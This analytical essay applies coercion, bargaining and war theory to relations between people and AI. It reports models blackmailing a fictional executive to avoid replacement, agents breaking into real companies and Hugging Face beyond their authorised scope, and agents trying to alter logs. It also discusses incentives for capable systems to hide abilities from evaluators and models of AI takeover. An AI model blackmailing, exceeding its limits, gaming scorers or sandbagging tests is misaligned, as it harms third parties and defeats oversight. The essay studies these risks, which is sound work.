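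Beings without ordinary adult autonomy can still be at the mercy of others. Rivera's examples of captives in *Coercion and Captivity* include circus elephants and children as well as prisoners of war. A model's simplicity or dependence therefore doesn't settle whether it can be captive. These examples don't answer the stronger objection that nobody can yet show that a language model suffers, whereas elephants plainly can.

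The dispute matters for judging whether developers wrong models, and on Wertheimer's account it can't be settled until the dispute about moral status is. It also matters for judging whether a model's agreement counts as consent. Kiener describes prison inmates who may feel unable to refuse anything their guards ask. If a company asked a model whether it consented to retraining, but would retrain it whatever it answered, a "yes" wouldn't be consent even if the model had the standing to give it.

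A threat can distort what a model writes if the model's behaviour depends on what it expects to happen to it. This is true whether or not the threat wrongs the model.

### Public and hidden transcripts

The political scientist James C. Scott studied how slaves, serfs and peasants spoke to those who had power over them. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he called the open dealings between the two sides the "public transcript" and what subordinates say to each other out of their masters' hearing the "hidden transcript". The book opens with an Ethiopian proverb in which a wise peasant bows deeply to a passing lord and silently farts. A lord who saw only the bow would overestimate how well his tenants thought of him, and what they said to his face would not correct his mistake.

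A model that would resist retraining has a reason to hide this if admitting it leads to retraining, even if the model doesn't resent the developer. Suppose one model in ten would resist, and the developer asks each model whether it would and retrains those that say yes. If all the models answer honestly, a "no" means that the model wouldn't resist. If those that would resist also say no, each "no" leaves the chance of resistance at one in ten, the same as before the developer asked. A model's admission would still be informative, because the model had a reason not to make it. Researchers have found that models sometimes misreport their dispositions when they expect developers to modify them.

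Training can also make a model's words uninformative without any strategy on the model's part. Scott's peasant deliberately hides what he thinks of the lord. A model that has received high scores for saying it welcomes correction may say so only because those words scored well, without hiding a contrary view. The developer can't easily tell this from concealment by looking at the model's behavior alone. Examining its activations might help, as when "BUT" appeared in Claude's activations while its text defended a choice it hadn't made. This is only loosely like a hidden transcript, because Scott's peasants worked out a shared view of the lord by talking among themselves, and a single word in a model's activations can't show that.

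Scott pointed out that the powerful have a hidden transcript too. Safety researchers put models into invented situations without telling them. They have good reason to do this, since a model may behave differently if it knows it is being tested. But a model that has learned about such tests has less reason to believe what people tell it. In one of Anthropic's experiments, company emails told a model that its replacement would have the same priorities. The model wrote, correctly, that the claim "cannot be verified".

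People can get more honest answers from AI models if they stop punishing unwelcome ones. Nottingham, in *We need to make ourselves people the models can come to*, compares a model to a clever child who has learned not to tell her parents things because they would panic. She suggests that if a model reports having had the chance to do something people might not approve of, people should avoid making it worse off for saying so, for instance by imposing restrictions it asks them not to impose.

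This is sensible for a model that discloses a temptation it resisted, but much harder to follow when the disclosure reveals a danger. A developer who learns that a model would deceive its users can't responsibly leave it as it is, but if the developer retrains it, later models may learn to keep quiet. Candour also helps the weaker party only if the stronger one wants to accommodate it. A reader commenting on Nottingham's essay warns that disabled students who explain their needs clearly to a school sometimes just help its officials find better grounds for refusing them.

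### A bargain that leaves people worse off

People are now the stronger party in most of these respects. If AI systems become much more capable, they might still treat people well because they need them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses bargaining theory to argue against relying on this. A bargain guarantees each side only what it would have if bargaining failed (its disagreement point). For people, that could be less than they had before AI existed.

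In his model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. Before AI, people had all of it. If they now receive a share *x*, their wellbeing is

*u* = 1 − exp(−*sx*),

where *s* measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, *s* was 1 and *x* was 1, so people's wellbeing was 1 − exp(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises *s*, which means people can live as well as before on fewer resources. The share that restores them to their old level, which Mohseni calls *x*ₕ, has to make *sx* equal to 1 again, so

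*x*ₕ = 1/*s*.

If AI doubles people's productivity, they need half of the resources to be as well off as before.

An AI that doesn't care about people will give them the share they need only if their help is worth it. Mohseni uses *θ* for the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity it would keep without them. If it gives people a share *x* of the resources and they cooperate, its output is proportional to 1 − *x*. If it keeps everything and works alone, its output is proportional to *θ*. It therefore gains from cooperation only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*. People need more than *x*ₕ, which is 0.5 when *s* is 2, so a deal that benefits both sides is then possible only while *θ* is below 0.5. The limit is lower if sustaining human labour and institutions takes more than half of the resources. The AI's overall capability doesn't affect the limit, because it multiplies the AI's output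 by the same factor in both cases.

Even below this limit, people may not get such a deal. Suppose the AI would be only a fifth as productive without people, and people would lose half their former wellbeing if bargaining failed. Suppose also that the AI can sustain their labour with a small share and has nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it can wait longer. It will then offer people about 19% of the resources, just enough to make agreeing no worse for them than failing to agree. The AI keeps 81%, which leaves it about four times as productive as it would be alone. People accept and end up half as well off as before AI. An even split would have restored them to their old level and still left the AI better off than on its own.

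The two sides could understand each other perfectly and still make this bargain. Judging it also depends on the baseline, because the AI's offer is acceptable compared with having no deal but leaves people much worse off than they were before AI. The AI doesn't have to threaten anyone, since people might fare badly without a deal just because it could outbid them for land and energy.

People have leverage over an AI because they can impose losses on it as well as withhold their help. If the AI no longer needs people at all and *s* is 2, they can keep their old level only if a breakdown would make the AI lose more than half of what it could produce with all the resources. A fixed amount of damage deters an AI less as it grows. Destroying 60 units of output is a serious threat to a system that produces 100 but a minor one to one that produces 10,000.

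Without either kind of leverage, people depend on how much the AI cares about them. Mohseni shows that if an AI always has uses for more resources, and these uses grow in value with its capability, the degree to which it must care about people approaches complete alignment. Much less care would be enough if the AI had a milder kind of goal.

### Promises and concealed abilities

An AI that expects to become more powerful might promise to keep treating people as it does now, but the promise is hard to believe because the AI will later be able to break it. Mohseni models this as a choice in which people can halt the AI's development and keep their present deal, or let it continue and bargain again from a weaker position. They halt if they expect the later deal to be worse for them, even when another deal would leave both sides better off. If the AI could bind itself to such a deal in advance,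 they would halt only when halting was efficient. He recommends arranging this while people still have leverage, because they will have to bargain for the arrangement too.

More alignment doesn't always help. In a numerical example, people halt development wastefully in 65% of later situations if the AI has no concern for them. The figure rises to 86% with an alignment of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, because a partly aligned AI gives people such a good deal at first that they have more to lose later. The wasteful halts disappear only when alignment is nearly complete.

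People also need to know how capable an AI is to decide when to halt it. Suppose they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If continuing is worth 10 to such a system, and evaluators catch 40% of attempts to hide ability, then hiding gains it 6 on average. The system therefore has an incentive to do badly on the tests unless doing so loses it more than 6 in other ways.

An aligned AI might also hide its ability so that people let it keep running and it can, for example, cure diseases. Mohseni proves that under certain conditions all highly capable systems hide their ability, whatever their alignment. These conditions include that capability and alignment are unrelated, and that highly capable systems are rare enough for people to let systems that seem weak keep running. Under these conditions, hiding ability is not evidence of misalignment. If a third of highly capable systems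 are misaligned, so are a third of those that hide.

This result depends on what "aligned" means. In the model, an aligned AI cares about people's wellbeing but still values continuing to run. An AI that also cared about letting people decide when to stop it might report its abilities honestly and accept the consequences. If many aligned systems were like that, concealment would suggest misalignment. Either way, Mohseni recommends against deciding to halt a system based on capability alone, because that rule gives every capable system a reason to hide its abilities.

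Mohseni's wider argument needs several assumptions that he states but doesn't prove. He assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will depend less on people, gain bargaining power, be harmed less by anything people can do to it, and be able to harm them more. The first assumption could be wrong if new tasks for people keep appearing. An AI that needs nothing from people might also leave them alone, in which case they would lose nothing when bargaining failed. Mohseni accepts this possibility but thinks it unlikely if the AI's goals can use unlimited resources, since it would then want what people have.

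In one part of the argument, he also assumes that versions of an AI that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. If aligned versions leave people a fifth of the resources and monitors catch half of the misaligned versions, which leave people nothing, each one caught has to lose at least 40% of its resources to stop misaligned versions from spreading. When the monitors are AI systems from the same population, having too many misaligned ones can allow them to spread, because fewer honest monitors remain to catch them.

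An AI's dependence on people does not protect all of them equally. If an AI can buy the same help from several groups, they undercut each other and none of them gains from its dependence. In Mohseni's example, an elite of 5% controls the computing that the AI needs. The elite stays better off than before until the AI is 92% independent, even if the AI is not aligned at all. Everyone else needs the AI to be well aligned when it is only 50% independent, though this gap depends on Mohseni's assumption that everyone else bargains from a weaker position. Control over AI may therefore protect the companies that have it long after it has stopped protecting their users.

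### Blackmail in a simulated company

AI systems can also threaten people. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described experiments on sixteen models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an AI agent that oversaw email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. From the emails, Alex learned that an executive called Kyle planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. In the main version, the researchers told Alex to serve American interests, which conflicted with the company's new direction. They varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its goal conflicted with the company's, and ran each version a hundred times per model.

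| Model | Blackmail with a goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail with replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |

No model attempted blackmail when it faced neither a goal conflict nor a threat of replacement. GPT-4.1 seems to have acted almost entirely to serve its assigned goal, while Claude Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmail even when its replacement would have had the same goals. In some chains of thought, the models described the plan as unethical before adopting it. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage made blackmail less common but came nowhere near preventing it.

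Under Nozick's account these were only attempts at coercion, since there was no real executive to give in. The threat could also have failed. Exposing the affair would have gained Alex nothing once Kyle had shut Alex down, so Kyle might have doubted the threat and gone ahead. Kiener mentions blackmail as a case in which the threatened act, such as reporting a crime, can be legitimate in itself, and the wrong lies in tying it to a demand. Alex's threat depended on knowledge, a kind of power that an email agent has and its overseer may overlook.

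The experiments were highly artificial. The researchers repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, and wrote the emails so that blackmail looked like the only way for Alex to protect its goals. The rates are therefore poor evidence of how often an ordinary email assistant would blackmail anyone, and Anthropic knew of no such case outside tests. But they do show that the models' training had not ruled out blackmail, and that the problem wasn't limited to one company's models.

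The models may also have suspected a test. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, in 21.4% of 500 runs it wrote that it was real, and it attempted blackmail in 55.1% of those runs. It attempted blackmail in only 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was in an evaluation. It may have behaved better when it thought someone was watching. Alternatively, whatever inclined the model to blackmail in a particular run may also have inclined it to treat the scenario as real.

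Later results are better but have the same weakness. In a similar 2026 test by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail only after the researchers suppressed its internal representations of the scenario as fake. When a model recognises a test, its overseer can treat its good behaviour only as part of the public transcript, which is how the less powerful act in front of the powerful.

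### Faster than a debating champion

Most influence involves no threat. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a person or an AI for about fourteen minutes, and rated it again. The researchers subtracted the change in ratings that followed a chat unrelated to politics.

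AI beat ordinary members of the public at persuasion by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with one of the human groups.

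The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They still lost, by 4.1 points. But the gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI's replies to about 51 words and delayed each one by about 92 seconds. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second. Over a six-turn conversation, that adds up to almost 1,800 words, compared with just over 300 from a debater.

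The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply, so the results don't suggest that it understood its listeners better than the debaters did. Someone can win an argument by producing more facts than the other person can answer or check, whatever either of them wants. This puts an overseer at a disadvantage when she has to judge a system's case for its own plan, particularly if she has only a few minutes. She might do better to make the system write briefly and slowly, as the researchers did.

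The researchers tested persuasion only in text conversations with research participants, not face to face. But AI's advantage extended beyond changing opinions. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

### Where counsel ends and manipulation begins

None of this makes the AI's persuasion wrong. Its instructions were to provide information, and someone who changes her mind because of relevant facts has received good advice. Manipulation would be different, but Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that anyone has found an exact way to distinguish it from good advice.

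All wants have earlier causes, and good advice can change them too. This makes it hard to define manipulation as interference with what someone really wants, as people tend to do. Checking whether someone pursues her goals intelligently doesn't show whether she was manipulated, since a person brainwashed by an AI system into wanting as many paperclips as possible might pursue them with great ingenuity.

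Suppose the system that studied the unexplained deaths wants the health official to approve its plan to drain the reservoir. It can tell her only true things and still choose whether to begin with the patients who may die next month or the farmers who will lose their water. If it knows which order will win her approval, choosing that order looks like manipulation. But it has to choose some order, as with the question about pigs, and it can't avoid knowing how its choice will affect her.

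One proposal is to ask whether the official would have approved in advance of the way her mind changed. Many people expect that trying heroin would make them want more of it, and they refuse to try it because they don't consider that an acceptable way to acquire a desire. The official could likewise decide beforehand that she is happy for statistics to change her mind but not for the system to exploit her exhaustion. This test rules out some clear cases, but it works less well for influences she hasn't thought of, and a system that knows more about persuasion than she does will know of more of them.

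A rough definition of manipulation may be enough for most purposes, since people already judge unclear cases without one. Coercion is easier to judge. Someone who hands her wallet to a robber still wants to keep it, and will say so once he has gone. But someone an AI system has successfully manipulated wants what the system led her to want, so asking her afterwards whether she minds won't settle whether it wronged her.

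Developers face the same difficulty when they retrain a model. If they train it to welcome the change and it then writes that it is glad, its response shows that the training worked, but not whether the earlier model had any reason to object.

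## When does misunderstanding between people and AI systems become dangerous?

Most misunderstandings between people and AI systems do little harm. A user asks for a summary, gets one that is too long and asks again. A misunderstanding becomes dangerous when one side acts on it before the other notices, and the action is hard to undo.

An AI system can misunderstand a request, for example by taking "organise" to mean "clear out". It can also misunderstand its situation and mistake a real company's computers for fake ones set up for a test. Either people or AI systems can also misjudge the other side's intentions or strength, so that the two end up fighting even though both would prefer peace.

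Some harm occurs when an AI system understands what people want but disregards it. Security incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether a system misunderstood what people wanted or disregarded it.

### Real companies in a simulated exercise

Before they release a model, developers test how well it can break into computers. In a common test, the capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a made-up scenario and has to retrieve secret information, the "flag", from another machine. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic initially managed to contact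 hadn't noticed.

According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, left the test environment connected to the internet without either company knowing. The models' prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. A model that came across a real company's systems therefore had good reason to think they were part of the exercise, particularly since such tests often include realistic details.

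The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. An internal research model broke into one company's application, which it believed was simulated. It later noticed that the computer belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped. This is the clearest case of harm caused by error, because the model stopped once it realised its mistake.

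Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, and wrote that its plan would then be a real attack and "NOT okay". It later decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. Presumably most of its training data came from earlier years, so the date looked invented. It then put harmful software on a public site. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on fifteen real systems. When automatic scanners installed it, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

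Mythos 5's mistake about its situation doesn't fully excuse what it did. The model settled on the conclusion that allowed it to finish the task and never reconsidered it. Even if it had been 90% sure that the internet was fake, the 10% chance that it was real would have been a good reason to stop, because a mistake would harm strangers. Anthropic also says that the model went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

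Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of an exercise. It obtained login credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the systems were real but carried on. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. This was a misunderstanding of what Anthropic had asked for, made easier by a prompt that set no limits.

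Anthropic says that when a model recognised a system as real and kept going, it was because the model assumed this was part of the challenge. But by the company's own account, only two of the four runs contain that reasoning. The other two look more like disregard. They could also show the same weakness as GPT-4o in the story of the mouldy crisps, when it knew a fact but didn't use it to decide what would happen next.

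Anthropic inferred these motives from what the models did and wrote. It found no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and a chain of thought can leave out the real reason for an action. Still, the models' behaviour fits the conclusion, since they kept trying to find the flags they had been assigned. It is less clear that newer models behave better. The research model was the newest of the three and the only one to stop, but the models faced different tasks, and Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents. A fairer comparison would put all three in the same situation and vary only the evidence that the target was real.

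A model that always suspects it is being tested would be safer in some situations and more dangerous in others. In the blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail more often when it took the scenario to be real. But in the capture-the-flag exercises, models did harm because they mistook real systems for fake ones.

### What OpenAI's agents knew

Earlier in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why. Three researchers working for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to message each other. About 700 of them joined the attack.

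Both sides had false beliefs. OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents, and it had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a flag, but the designers of the test estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way.

The agents had already worked out what the flags were without doing the tasks, but they thought that an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for this. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they got the flags, so they could have received a perfect score just by submitting them. Instead they spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of finding out how the scorer worked.

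To study the agents' motives, the investigators had an AI model label the reasons that 100 of them gave around the time they joined. According to the labels, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. Another agent had assigned the work to 25 of them. Many agents had more than one reason.

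The false belief about the scorer explains why the agents wanted to get into Hugging Face, but not why they were willing to do so when their instructions clearly limited them to the one flaw. In the transcripts that METR sampled for this question, agents often wrote that their actions were unintended, and none concluded that the attack was part of its task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

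This is strong evidence of disregard. If the agents had known the truth about the scorer, most of them would probably have left Hugging Face alone, but only because they would have had an easier way to cheat. They would have been just as willing to ignore OpenAI's limits, and the test results would have shown that they had succeeded.

The agents may have been partly confused about whose instructions counted. They received assignments from one another, and one researcher told the investigators that their training had included collaborating with other agents. When one agent considered emailing a real person for access to some data, it asked the group for permission and dropped the idea after another agent objected. It seems to have treated the group as an authority, although nobody at OpenAI had given the group that role. Even so, an agent hasn't misunderstood its user if it writes down what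 the user has authorised and then does something else.

How much to trust these conclusions depends on how the investigators reached them. The agents tried hard to alter the records of their actions but showed no sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, which makes their written reasoning better evidence than it might have been. But there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-fragments long, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

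GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had deceptively given harmful code a harmless description, and METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels for the 100 agents carefully, so the counts based on them are rough. The agents' own sentences about scope are better evidence, because people could read them directly.

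The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Developers can't tell from that total alone how many of the agents were mistaken and how many disregarded their limits.

METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, which would help to separate the two. At OpenAI, the investigators couldn't run the research model that made up about 95% of the attackers, because the company had blocked access to it. With access, they could have put the model in the same situation, told it the truth about the scorer, and seen whether it still broke its rules when that was the only way to pass.

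### A bargaining model of war

Mistakes about strength and intentions would do far more damage than they did in these incidents if AI systems were able to fight a war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein studies this possibility using a model that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995. War is wasteful because the two sides could instead divide what they are fighting over roughly as a war would on average, and avoid the damage. The model is meant to explain why they sometimes fight anyway.

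Suppose people and a group of AI systems are in conflict over resources worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. People think they have a 0.7 chance of winning everything. War is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to them, and they will refuse any deal that gives them less. The AI side puts its own chance at 0.6, so it will refuse anything less than 50. These minimums add up to 110, but there is only 100 to divide, so no deal is acceptable to both sides.

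Now suppose both sides agree that people have a 0.6 chance of winning a war and the AI side has a 0.4 chance. People demand at least 50 and the AI side at least 30, so any deal that gives people between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

In general, let *S* be the value of the stakes, *p*ₕ and *p*ₐ the chances of winning that the human and AI sides each assign to themselves, and *c*ₕ and *c*ₐ their costs of war. A bargain exists if the two demands fit within the stakes:

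(*p*ₕ*S* − *c*ₕ) + (*p*ₐ*S* − *c*ₐ) ≤ *S*

Dividing by *S* and rearranging gives

*p*ₕ + *p*ₐ ≤ 1 + (*c*ₕ + *c*ₐ)/*S*.

The right-hand side is 1.2 in the example. Accurate estimates would add up to 1, so the two sides can overrate themselves by a total of 0.2 before bargaining fails. If the war would be more destructive, they can be more overconfident and still reach a bargain.

Peace requires the two sides' estimates of who would win to be compatible, but not necessarily accurate. If both sides wrongly believe that people have a 0.9 chance of winning, they can still make a deal, though it will favour people more than people's real strength justifies.

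An error can even prevent a war, and correcting it on only one side can make war more likely. Suppose people's true chance of winning is 0.7 but they put it at 0.5, while the AI side overestimates its own chance at 0.6. The estimates add up to 1.1, and a bargain is possible. If people then run better tests and learn their true chance, the total rises to 1.3 and no bargain exists unless they can convince the AI side too.

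### Why people and AI might disagree about who would win

Goldstein considers only AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as people. He excludes much weaker systems because they would pose little threat. He also excludes systems far stronger than humanity because they would lose almost nothing in a conflict with us, like people stepping on an anthill. His argument therefore doesn't apply to the kind of AI Conitzer had in mind when he compared humans to ants.

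Within this range, he expects unusually large disagreements about the chance of victory. Developers measure AI systems with tests, but nobody knows how to convert a percentage of correct answers into a chance of winning a war. People and AI have no record of earlier wars with each other. A war might take place mostly on computer networks, and biological weapons might do nothing to software. People also can't easily read a system's plans from its internal computations, and a system that behaves predictably in tests may surprise them elsewhere.

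Goldstein recognises that all this might leave the two sides equally uncertain, in which case they could still agree on the odds, so he gives reasons why their estimates might diverge. The two sides may weigh evidence differently, and each has a reason to bluff about its strength. People may also be overconfident because they can't imagine AI systems as anything but obedient tools. If people were certain of winning in the example above, they would demand 90, and bargaining would fail if the AI side put its own chance above 0.2.

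The suggestion about evidence is the hardest to assess. Language models learned much of their reasoning from human writing, so their forecasts might resemble ours. But Mythos 5 concluded from the year 2026 that its surroundings were fake, an inference that nobody living in 2026 would make. A system that reasons like a person on most subjects could still reach a very different conclusion about a war if that conclusion depended on a few such judgements.

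Private knowledge may be a bigger problem. Mohseni argues that capable AI systems may have reason to conceal some of their abilities. A system that had done so would know more about its own strength than people did. It couldn't correct their estimate just by telling them, because a weaker system would also gain from claiming the same strength.

Misjudging the other side could also make a war worse. Goldstein describes a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets a payoff of 0.4. If both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Choosing limited war is therefore worthwhile only if a side thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

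The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can settle on limits in a war without discussion by using focal points, which are limits that stand out to both sides, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and other weapons. Focal points work best when each side has something similar to lose. An army may spare the enemy's cities, for example, because it wants the enemy to spare its own. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, and the data centres they run on may be in human cities. Each side might then be willing to stop somewhere but not know where the other would expect to stop.

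### Wars that better information wouldn't prevent

Bargaining can also fail when the two sides agree about everything, usually because one of them is becoming stronger and can't be held to its promises. Goldstein expects AI systems to gain power from more data and computing, from abilities that appear suddenly, and perhaps from improving themselves.

Suppose people and the AI side have to divide 100 this year and another 100 next year, and whoever wins a war this year takes both. People would win a war with probability 0.8 this year, but only 0.2 next year. A war would set each side back 10, so fighting this year is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to people. If they wait, the AI side could let them have all of this year's 100. But next year it could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it wouldn't leave them more than 30. Waiting is worth at most 130, so people attack this year.

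Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 160 over the two years and the AI side 40, because fighting today is worth only 30 to the AI side. But the AI side would have to accept 40 next year, when it could get 70 by going to war. People know this, so they don't believe its promise to keep the deal.

Slower change makes peace easier to keep. If people's chance of winning fell only to 0.6, the AI side would demand 30 next year, which would leave people as much as 70. Waiting could then be worth up to 170, more than the 150 they would expect from attacking. Goldstein is therefore particularly worried about abilities that appear suddenly. He also points out that some concessions themselves change the balance of power. An AI system that accepts an off switch weakens its position in every later negotiation, and people weaken theirs if they allow it to improve itself.

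### Trust or preempt

People may also attack an AI system because they fear that it will attack them. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) describes a game in which people can either trust an AI system or shut it down preemptively, while the system can either cooperate or take over.

The system earns 1 unit of reward at every step while it keeps running. At each step, people shut it down with probability *p*. It values a reward one step away at a fraction *γ* of a reward now. If it cooperates, it can expect a total of

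1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)).

If it takes over, it pays a cost *C* and misses one step's reward, but after that nobody can shut it down. Taking over is therefore worth

*γ*/(1 − *γ*) − *C*.

With *γ* at 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, cooperating is worth 50.25 and taking over is worth 99 − *C*. The system gains by taking over if *C*, its loss from doing so, is less than 48.75. If the risk of shutdown is only 0.1%, cooperating is worth about 91, and the system gains by taking over only if *C* is less than about 8.

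These numbers show how fear of an attack can cause one. Suppose taking over would directly lose the system 20. At a 0.1% risk of shutdown, it would be about 12 worse off overall if it took over, so it cooperates. People then hear a false rumour that it will take over and become readier to shut it down, which raises the risk to 1%. The system would now gain almost 29 by taking over, so people's response to the rumour has made it true. An investigator arriving now would find that each side's beliefs about the other were correct.

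People can do harm through fear even if the system never turns hostile. Suppose they would lose 10 by shutting down a harmless system and 1,000 by trusting a hostile one. They should shut it down whenever they think there is more than about a 1% chance that it is hostile. Saklakov therefore concludes that a system has to be visibly safe as well as safe, because otherwise people may rationally strike first against one that would not have attacked. He adds that it may be impossible in practice to calculate whether a complex system would gain from taking over, although the mathematical results he relies on concern the hardest cases.

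Saklakov's main theorem assumes that both sides know each other's incentives. If the system would lose by taking over, trust and cooperation can be stable, since neither side gains by changing its choice alone. If the system would gain, people can't safely trust it and conflict follows. A system that would exactly break even has no reason to attack people who trust it, so Saklakov's claim that the same result holds in that case is too strong.

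The model also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If takeovers succeeded only half the time, and failure meant shutdown, an attempt would be worth 49.5 − *C*. At a 1% risk of shutdown, that is less than the 50.25 from cooperating, even if *C* were zero. Whether the system attacks can therefore depend on how strong it believes it is.

### Can accurate understanding lead to war?

The main objection to blaming conflict on misunderstanding is that when two parties have opposed goals, perfect understanding may just show one of them that it would gain by fighting. Saklakov's theorem supports this. An AI system that wrongly thought a takeover had only a 50% chance of working would cooperate, but might attack if it learned that success was certain.

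Fearon's model supports a different answer. It assumes that the two sides want the same resources and that neither cares about the other. But if they agree about the odds of winning and can rely on each other's promises, there is always some deal that both prefer to war. One side may prefer fighting to the status quo, but not to every possible bargain. The two models disagree partly because people in the trust-or-preempt game can only trust the system or shut it down, and cannot offer it a deal.

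In the example with the rumour, people could also remove the system's reason to attack by going back to a 0.1% risk of shutdown. They would keep the off switch but use it less readily. This would work only if the system believed they would stick to it and people were right about how much the system would lose by taking over.

As in Mohseni's model, a bargain can still leave the weaker side badly off. If the AI side has a 0.99 chance of winning and war would reduce its payoff by only 1, it will demand at least 98 of the 100, and people are better off accepting the remaining 2, or even nothing, than fighting.

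The objection is therefore right that understanding doesn't guarantee safety, but people still have no reason to prefer ignorance about AI systems. People who know that a system would lose by fighting can avoid a needless shutdown, and if it would gain, they are better off finding out while they can still stop it. There is a better case for keeping a hostile system ignorant of its own strength, but people would need to understand the system well to know that it was hostile, and they couldn't count on it to stay ignorant.

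To decide whether an error caused some harm, it helps to ask what would have happened if the mistaken side had known the truth and nothing else had changed. The research model in Anthropic's test would have left the company alone, since it stopped when it learned the company was real. People and AI who put their own chances of winning at 0.7 and 0.6 would have had a deal available if both had known the real odds. Opus 4.7 carried on after it knew its target was real, so by then a false belief about the situation was no longer the cause, though in two runs a mistake about the task may have been. The war over next year's resources would have happened anyway, because neither side was mistaken.

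The attack on Hugging Face shows why this question has to be asked about each belief separately. The agents would probably not have attacked if they had known the truth about the scorer. But many of them already knew what OpenAI permitted, so telling them would not have stopped them.

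## What would let each side believe the other?

Suppose OpenAI had told the agents that attacked Hugging Face the truth, which was that its scorer didn't check how they got the flags. The agents might not have believed it, since a company hoping to catch cheats could have sent the same message. People face a similar difficulty when a model says it can safely work without supervision, because a model that just wanted less supervision would say the same thing.

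Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much cheap talk can convey when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants a different outcome.

### How much talk alone can convey

Suppose an AI system knows how much freedom it can safely have, on a scale from 0 to 100, while its developer thinks every number is equally likely. The developer wants to grant exactly the safe amount, but the system always wants 5 points more. For each of them, the harm from a decision grows with the square of its distance from the amount they want. Lecture slides from Columbia University use much the same example.

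If the developer believed exact reports, a model whose true number was 60 would report 65. The developer would learn to subtract 5, the model would start adding 10, and soon the numbers would mean nothing. But vague reports can still convey some information. Sobel and Crawford show that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the speaker in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth.

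The developer responds to each message by granting the midpoint of the interval it stands for. A model whose true number lies on the border between two intervals must be equally happy with either message, or the border would be somewhere else. With squared errors, this makes each interval longer than the one below it by four times the model's bias. If *b* is the bias as a fraction of the scale and the lowest interval has length *x*, then *N* intervals fill the scale when

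*Nx* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1) = 1.

Since *x* has to be positive, *N* different messages are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1.

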